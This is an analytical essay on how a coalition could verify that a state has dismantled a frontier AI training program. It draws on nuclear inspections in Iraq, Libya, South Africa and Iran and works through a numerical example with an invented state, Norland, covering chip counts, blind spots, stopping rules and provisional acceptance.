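Coalition members may not agree on what they are asking for. In early 1999 the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm fully before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, later blamed part of the trouble on vague wording in the original resolution, which left both sides room to argue about what inspectors could do. Iraq often complained that whatever it did, the inspectors would want more. Its own false declarations had prompted many of the further questions, but an honest state would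 face the same problem if the coalition never wrote down what would be enough.

Some coalition members may gain more from a refusal than from an agreement. In the 1950s President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would fly over each other's territory. War on the Rocks notes that Washington would have gained a great deal of intelligence if Moscow had accepted, and a propaganda victory if it had refused. In the early 1980s the United States demanded missile inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections at home. A coalition can test its demands by asking whether each member would admit inspectors on the same terms.

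Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and the United States would have been reassured, if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. The last months before the war cast doubt on whether the United States would have been reassured. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq never denied it entry, according to Arms Control Today's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. Iraq still obstructed private interviews with scientists and left many questions unanswered, but more access did not prevent the invasion. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, later said that the American and British governments "chose to ignore" its reports, according to a news story by the journalist Patrick Worsnip.

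A state can lose an agreed reward even if it complies. Rashed (2025) points out in *From Tripoli to Tehran* that the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. A government that wants to disclose something therefore has to consider how long the other side's current leaders will be in office.

The critique of *AI 2040* raises a similar problem. In the scenario, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose their own in doing so. The critic argues that neither government would accept this without rules for settling disputes before they escalated that far, and that a government could use the threat for purposes unrelated to AI safety. For example, a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain an advantage if both sides lost theirs. The project replied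 that its loose arrangement would still be better than no agreement, and invited the critic to propose better rules.

### Did disarmament cost Gaddafi his life?

Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 and 2004. In 2011 an uprising with Western military support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korean officials have since cited his fate to justify their own weapons, and Iranian officials have made similar statements, according to *Giving Up on the Bomb*, a Wilson Center essay by the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, who described the cheater's dilemma.

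Gaddafi had foreseen the danger. His son Saif al-Islam said that one of the hardest questions in 2003 was whether giving up the program would make it easier for Western powers to support a revolt. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Libya asked for a security guarantee and did not get one, though negotiators hinted at sales of military equipment. Rashed quotes Saif al-Islam as claiming that the United States had "committed itself to defend us." The two accounts may differ because of a real misunderstanding, since exactly what the negotiators promised remains unclear.

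Whether disarmament caused Gaddafi's fall depends largely on whether Libya could have had a bomb by 2011. Saif al-Islam and the program's last director both thought the program had been about five years from the threshold and would have reached it around 2008. Braut-Hegghammer calls that estimate clearly unrealistic, given the program's long record of failure. Kelley also rejects the idea that Gaddafi's death proves cooperating with inspectors is a mistake. He thinks Libya had no real weapon program to lose, only a set of documents it had no means of using.

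The evidence favors the skeptics. Libya had got only one centrifuge running in more than twenty years, and an unfinished program might have given foreign governments another reason to attack. Libya also still had nearly half its declared mustard agent when the uprising began, and that did not deter those governments. But nobody can know how those eight years would have gone if Libya had kept its program, and a ruler deciding whether to disclose one may not want to risk his life on the historians' view.

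Libya's leaders were also unhappy long before 2011. The officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated. They had expected an economic revival that did not come, and they resented suggestions that they had given in because they feared Saddam's fate. The coalition could have addressed some of these complaints with little effort, for instance by treating Libya with more respect.

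### What could make disclosure safer

*Managed access* lets a state answer a specific question for inspectors while revealing as little else as possible. One useful precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but considered the risk acceptable. Soviet leaders dropped their objections after concluding that their military was mainly trying to hide its own waste and incompetence. Fingerprints of network traffic could serve a similar purpose in data centers. But managed access works best at sites that inspectors already know about, so it is much less useful for showing that a declaration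 is complete.

An amnesty would address the fear that admitting an old violation will bring punishment. South Africa obtained something similar when the IAEA agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers, since the answers might have led to prosecutions. A coalition could set a period in which a state may correct its declaration without penalty, for example by admitting that it had smuggled chips. An omission discovered later would then be stronger evidence of cheating, because an honest state would have had less reason to leave anything out. However, an amnesty for the state wouldn't protect smugglers from prosecutors in other countries, or officials from their own ruler. A state might also ignore the amnesty if it expected a second one.

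Inspectors who answer to no rival government would reduce the risk of spying. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, after the UNSCOM scandal, a UN panel recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. The Iraq Inquiry adds that inspectors' relations with intelligence agencies were to be "one-way only," so governments could give inspectors information but get none back.

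Coe and Vaynman see this remedy as limited because one side may fear that the neutral body will conceal cheating, and the other may fear that a rival will infiltrate it. Neutral states may also lack the necessary experts. Kelley notes that inspectors who examine nuclear weapon designs have to come from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have such weapons. Most people who have trained frontier AI models work for companies in the United States and China, so a neutral body would have to train its own specialists or borrow them from the main rivals.

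Exchanging concessions and rewards in stages gives each side less to gain by breaking its word. If a state gives up everything first in return for a reward worth 100, the coalition saves 100 by refusing to pay. If they exchange a tenth at a time, refusing saves only 10 and puts the rest of the deal at risk. Libya gave up nearly everything at the start, so it had little left to withhold when the benefits fell short of its expectations. Staging suits chips, which a state can surrender in batches, but not a list of secret sites, which it can't take back once disclosed. The coalition may also withhold the last payment, since it has nothing further to gain by making it.

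A credible security guarantee would remove the main reason for secrecy in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because an unarmed state would no longer fear an opportunist. But the guarantee would come from the same governments the state distrusts, and a new leader could abandon it. A treaty ratified by many countries would be harder to abandon than one president's promise. Even so, few democracies would agree to protect a foreign ruler against an uprising by his own people, which was the danger Gaddafi had in mind.

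## What body of evidence could persuade a skeptical coalition?

A cooperative state could probably persuade a neutral observer with methods that mostly exist today, provided it keeps its records and chips intact until inspectors have examined them. An observer who starts out 70 percent sure that the state is cheating would be much harder to persuade. Her doubt would stay above a strict threshold if there were even a small chance that a hidden program could evade every method. She might still accept the state's claim provisionally, on terms that limit the harm if the state is cheating.

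As an example, an invented state called Norland has acquired 400,000 H100-equivalents and trained frontier models at three sites with a staff of 600. It now says it has closed the program, but it wants to keep 150,000 chips to run its existing models. The coalition limits training to 10^26 FLOP.

### The order of the steps

1. Norland freezes the program and preserves the evidence. It stops all training, cancels its chip orders, and forbids staff and contractors to delete logs or throw away dead chips. It publishes a hash of its records the same day, so that any later change will show.
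2. Norland declares what it had, what it did and what it still holds. It does this before the coalition reveals what it already knows, because a dishonest state would admit to that much and no more.
3. Inspectors copy the records and count the chips. They test a sample to make sure the chips work, and compare the count with the sellers' invoices.
4. Norland destroys or exports its surplus chips while inspectors watch.
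5. Inspectors search for anything the declaration left out. Interviews and satellite surveys can start earlier, but inspectors will make better use of a limited number of site visits once the records suggest where to look.
6. Inspectors monitor the remaining chips and keep looking for undeclared ones.

Suppose the inspectors count 379,000 working chips and 12,000 dead ones, which leaves 9,000 missing. Those 9,000 would need almost eleven months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The coalition tolerates a gap of up to 32,000 chips, the number that could complete that run in 90 days, so Norland passes and can now dispose of 229,000 surplus chips.

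If Norland had shredded the surplus before the inspectors arrived, they would have had to take its word for 238,000 chips, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Even if it had shown them the fragments, they could not have told how many of the chips had worked. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is not to destroy evidence before analyzing it thoroughly. He would keep even the remains. In Iraq, inspectors stopped tracking equipment once they had destroyed it, and the remnants disappeared.

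One argument for destroying things quickly is that inspectors may have to leave early, which Kelley thinks the inspectors in Iraq were right to worry about. Norland, too, could expel its inspectors halfway through the count and keep all 379,000 working chips. The coalition can reduce this risk without destroying anything by having the fast cables between the racks removed and stored abroad, or by shipping the surplus chips intact to a member state and examining them there, as the United States did with Libya's centrifuges. It should find a willing recipient early. When inspectors tried to remove Iraq's highly enriched uranium in 1993, environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste.

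Inspectors also need to preserve their own records. Kelley recommends giving someone on each team the job of documenting everything, as crime-scene teams do. Inspectors made hundreds of observations in South Africa that nobody summarized. In 2002, new American analysts working on Iraq started almost from scratch and often reused intelligence from the 1980s. Norland would also benefit from a good archive, because without one it might have to answer the same accusation twice.

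### What each kind of evidence can exclude

No single method covers every way of hiding a program. The table shows which ways each method could make very unlikely, which it would miss, and whether inspectors could use it in December 2026.

| Evidence | Hidden program it would exclude | Hidden program it leaves open | Does the method exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip balance | One using many chips from recorded purchases | One using chips that appear in no record | Counting does; complete sales records don't |
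| Witnessed destruction or export | One using the surplus chips | One using undeclared chips | Yes |
| Cross-checked records | Secret runs on declared machines | A separate team with its own records | Yes, but no known inspection has tried it on AI |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The old team carrying on elsewhere | A new team of loyal outsiders | Yes, with unknown reliability |
| Search by satellite, power use and supplier records | One large site | Many small sites, or one inside a steel plant | Yes for large sites |
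| Checks on chips still in use | Training in declared data centers | Training anywhere else | Crude limits do; the rest are prototypes or designs |
| Witnessed deletion of weights | None | One using a copy on a portable drive | No method can show that every copy is gone |

National intelligence could help with every row. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can gather it without anyone's agreement, but other countries find it hard to check. They count intelligence as one of six largely independent layers of verification for AI, along with interviews, whistleblower programs and three kinds of technical monitoring. They think any one of the six, fully developed, could verify compliance alone.

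That independence is plausible for a network tap and a whistleblower, because they would fail for different reasons. It is less plausible for whistleblowers and interviews, because a state can defeat both by staffing its secret program with loyal outsiders. A state-owned electricity company could falsify one set of bills and mislead both the inspectors who check the records and those who look for hidden sites. A coalition that treated such evidence as independent would become too confident.

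### The case in numbers

Suppose every check on Norland turns out well. The next table gives the chance of each result if Norland is honest and if it is cheating. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI. The table counts interviews and whistleblowers as one strand of evidence, and it leaves out the deletion of weights because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

| Result | Chance if honest | Chance if cheating | Likelihood ratio |
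|---|---|---|---|
| Chip gap is within the tolerance | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Records agree with one another | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Interviews and whistleblowers reveal nothing | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Search for hidden sites finds nothing | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Checks on remaining chips find no training | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

If the strands are independent, their ratios multiply to 60. But Norland might have a program that none of them can reach, perhaps on a military base, with smuggled chips and a staff that never worked for the declared program. Let b be the chance that a hidden program, if there is one, is of this kind. Such a program would not affect the results at all, so the chance of getting these results from a cheating Norland, divided by the chance of getting them from an honest one, is

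b + (1 − b) / 60

When b is 5 percent, this equals 0.066, and the combined likelihood ratio falls from 60 to about 15. The table tracks the two observers as the results arrive.

| After | Neutral, no blind spot | Skeptic, no blind spot | Neutral, 5% blind spot | Skeptic, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Chip balance | 10% | 37% | 11% | 40% |
| Records | 4% | 19% | 6% | 25% |
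| Interviews and whistleblowers | 2% | 10% | 4% | 19% |
| Site search | 1% | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Checks on remaining chips | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 13% |

The coalition will admit a state only if the probability that it is cheating is below 5 percent, a threshold that assumes admitting a cheat would do nineteen times as much harm as refusing an honest state. The neutral observer's estimate is below 5 percent with or without a blind spot. The skeptic's is below 5 percent if there is no blind spot but 13 percent if there is one. These five strands of evidence would satisfy her only if the blind spot were smaller than about 0.6 percent, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that.

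The size of the blind spot matters more than the exact ratios. Halving the chip balance's ratio from 4 to 2 would make the skeptic end at 16 percent, while doubling the blind spot from 5 to 10 percent would make her end at 21. A foreign smuggler's accounts could therefore be more useful to the coalition than a more precise count of declared chips.

By the same figures, if Norland had shredded its surplus chips and papers beforehand, the first two strands would provide no evidence. The other three would leave the neutral observer at 8 percent and the skeptic at 33 percent, so Norland would fail to persuade either of them even if it were honest.

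Even an honest state will often fail a check. On these figures, an honest Norland has only a 44 percent chance of passing all five. If it passed the other four but its records didn't agree, the neutral observer's estimate would end at about 6 percent, slightly above the threshold. The coalition therefore needs time to follow up a bad result.

### Should the coalition agree in advance when to stop?

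A stopping rule would specify before inspections begin what Norland has to show and when the coalition will end its investigation. The best argument for one comes from Iraq. According to Kelley, the United States was still pressing the IAEA's team in 2003 to announce publicly that there were "unsettled issues." The issues were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved, so they could have justified inspections indefinitely.

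The main argument against a stopping rule is that a cheating state can plan around it. If Norland knows the coalition will tolerate 32,000 missing chips, it can hide 31,000. The drafters also can't foresee every kind of gap, and governments that have closed a file may be reluctant to admit they closed it too early. These problems are reasons to write the rule carefully, but they don't justify doing without one, since the likely alternative is that each government keeps the file open as long as that suits it. The coalition could publish a tolerance of 16,000 chips, half of what it can accept, and keep its inspection plans secret. A program that stayed just under the published figure would then need about six months to complete a forbidden run.

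The rule should count a gap only if it could matter to a training run above the limit. Norland's 9,000 missing chips would be recorded but would not block acceptance, and a lost invoice for office furniture would not count. The list should also exclude questions that no evidence could answer, such as whether Norland has kept a copy of its model weights.

Deciding who should judge the evidence is harder. Kelley thinks UNSCOM, the UN's first inspection body in Iraq, benefited from having a single job with a logical end point. The IAEA had to keep working with Iraq afterward, and he writes that this often made it less aggressive. But the staff of a temporary body lose their jobs when the investigation ends, which gives them a reason to keep raising questions. One solution is to give a temporary team two years to examine Norland's past activities and leave monitoring to a permanent body. The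 team would report what it found and how confident it was, and coalition members would vote on whether to accept the result.

The default outcome also matters. If closing the file requires unanimity, one hostile government can keep it open forever. If the file closes automatically unless two-thirds of the members vote to extend it and name the gap that concerns them, a few friendly governments can block the extension and protect a cheating state. Because L is much larger than W, the coalition should probably require a positive vote to accept Norland, but not a unanimous one.

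Late tips need a separate rule. In 1992, informants told the IAEA that Iraq had produced highly enriched uranium and buried it in graveyards. The claim did not fit the technical evidence, because Iraq had never mastered enrichment and inspectors had accounted for all the material it had imported. Digging up unspecified graveyards would also have caused an uproar. Kelley describes how such false information surfaced repeatedly, leaked to the press, and was treated as evidence that inspectors weren't pursuing every claim.

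A tip should therefore reopen Norland's file only if it is new, specific enough to check, and serious enough to matter if true. Suppose the neutral observer puts the chance that Norland is cheating at 3 percent when an informant names a warehouse, and that such a tip is three times as likely if Norland is cheating as if it isn't. Her estimate rises to about 8 percent. That is above the threshold, so the coalition shouldn't ignore the tip, but visiting the warehouse is a much less drastic step than expelling Norland. If the visit finds nothing, the coalition should publish the result and refuse to investigate the same claim again without new evidence.

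### One verdict or provisional acceptance?

A single verdict would give Norland something definite in return for its cooperation. The coalition would lift its sanctions or admit Norland to the agreement, and couldn't easily reverse that decision. But the verdict would cover only the period that inspectors had examined, and a state that kept 150,000 chips could restart training within weeks.

Under provisional acceptance, Norland would join at once but receive some of the benefits later, while inspectors stayed and the coalition reviewed the case each year. This could persuade the skeptic, who puts the chance that Norland is cheating at 13 percent. She would accept Norland if these terms reduced the harm from admitting a cheat from nineteen times the harm from refusing an honest state to about 6.5 times or less.

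Monitoring Norland's declared chips would not reduce the harm by that much. About three-quarters of her remaining doubt concerns a program in the blind spot, which the monitors wouldn't see. Even if monitoring prevented all the harm in the other cases, the average would fall only from nineteen times W to about fourteen, and the threshold would rise to between 6 and 7 percent. To make up the difference, the coalition would also have to cut the harm from the program it can't see to about eight and a half times W, less than half the original figure.

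The other members could keep the ability to resume their own training quickly, so that a secret program could not gain a long lead before they responded, but Norland would then have reason to doubt that the others had stopped. Renewing the agreement yearly would let members leave without a crisis if new evidence appeared, though it would also give an honest Norland less security. Which drawback is worse depends on how dangerous a secret lead would be, and the skeptic and Norland are unlikely to agree about that.

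Inspectors would also have to use their powers regularly. Kelley says the IAEA can in theory demand "special inspections" but has forfeited this right in practice by hardly using it for about fifty years. He mentions two minor exceptions: Romania, which admitted its violations and invited the agency to investigate in 1992, and North Korea, which refused a special inspection in 1993. Because these inspections are so rare, demanding one amounts to an accusation and can start a diplomatic crisis. Norland's agreement could instead require a fixed number of short-notice visits every year, some to sites chosen at random, so that a request would not imply suspicion.

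### What happened when monitoring stopped in Iran

A state can end monitoring at any time, and other states can make it impossible. Both have happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it planned a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to examine it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the attack. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

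The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) reported that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium, meaning a break in the record of visits, seals, cameras and reports that shows previously verified material is still there. Inspectors rely on this record because they don't weigh everything on every visit.

Attempts to restore it have failed. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran terminated it ten weeks later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that in June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signaled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of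 an interim deal between the United States and Iran, but Iran said the visits would happen only after a final deal.

In mid-November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports that at the end of the month Iran was still rejecting the agency's inspection demands and wanted it to condemn the strikes.

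When the bombing began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by early December 2026 nobody had checked it for almost eighteen months.

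Inspectors may be able to recover some of the lost knowledge. They have a recent baseline for uranium, so if Iran let them back they could weigh what remained, although they might struggle to tell material lost in the bombing from material Iran had moved. Centrifuges are harder to account for, because Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022. The agency says it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made. Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

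A break in monitoring would do more damage in Norland, because chips keep no record of past calculations. On a fast network, its 150,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP in 19 days, and Norland would still have the resulting model after the inspectors returned. The coalition should therefore treat any break of more than about two weeks as long enough for a forbidden run. Norland could raise that limit by keeping fewer chips or only slow connections between its racks.

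Confidence would also fade quickly. Suppose the neutral observer's estimate is 3 percent when monitoring stops, and Norland then has a 1 percent chance of restarting each month. Her estimate would pass 5 percent in the third month and reach 19 percent after eighteen months, even with no new evidence of cheating. The skeptic's would rise from 13 percent to 28 percent over the same period.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume that the refusing state has also committed a substantive one. Iran's case shows why that presumption should depend on the circumstances. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports Iran's argument that it has no solid guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks." A country that expects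 more bombing might refuse even if it had nothing to hide. The refusal still leaves other governments without the assurance they had before. The IAEA says it can't verify that Iran has diverted no material, but it doesn't say that Iran has diverted any.

Norland's agreement should make the same distinction. If monitoring stopped for any reason, the coalition would suspend the benefits that depended on monitoring, but it would not declare that Norland had cheated. Members would also promise not to attack the inspected sites or use inspection data for targeting. Norland might not believe the promise, but without it Norland would have a ready excuse for ending the inspections.

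### Judging the evidence is still political

One might object that all these procedures only postpone a political decision. On 10 June 2026, the IAEA's board of 35 governments voted on the agency's findings about Iran. In its resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the board deeply regretted Iran's failure to provide information and access. The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. All the members had the same report from the inspectors, but they had to decide for themselves how much to blame Iran and how much to blame the countries that had bombed it.

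The objection is right about the most important numbers. No inspector can measure the harm of admitting a cheat, and governments will choose the figure that suits their interests. They can also choose the likelihood ratios, since a government that wants to keep Norland out can always say that the blind spot is 20 percent. Some may go further and attack the inspectors. Kelley warns that the best way for a state to keep nuclear weapons is to undermine confidence in the people looking for them.

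Still, the coalition can make it harder for members to change their standards later. Before inspections begin, each government could deposit a sealed statement of its starting estimate, its threshold and the results that would lead it to accept Norland. The coalition would open the statements after the inspectors report. A government could still vote against its own statement, but it would have to explain what had changed. If a government can't name any result that would satisfy it, Norland should learn that before it opens its sites.
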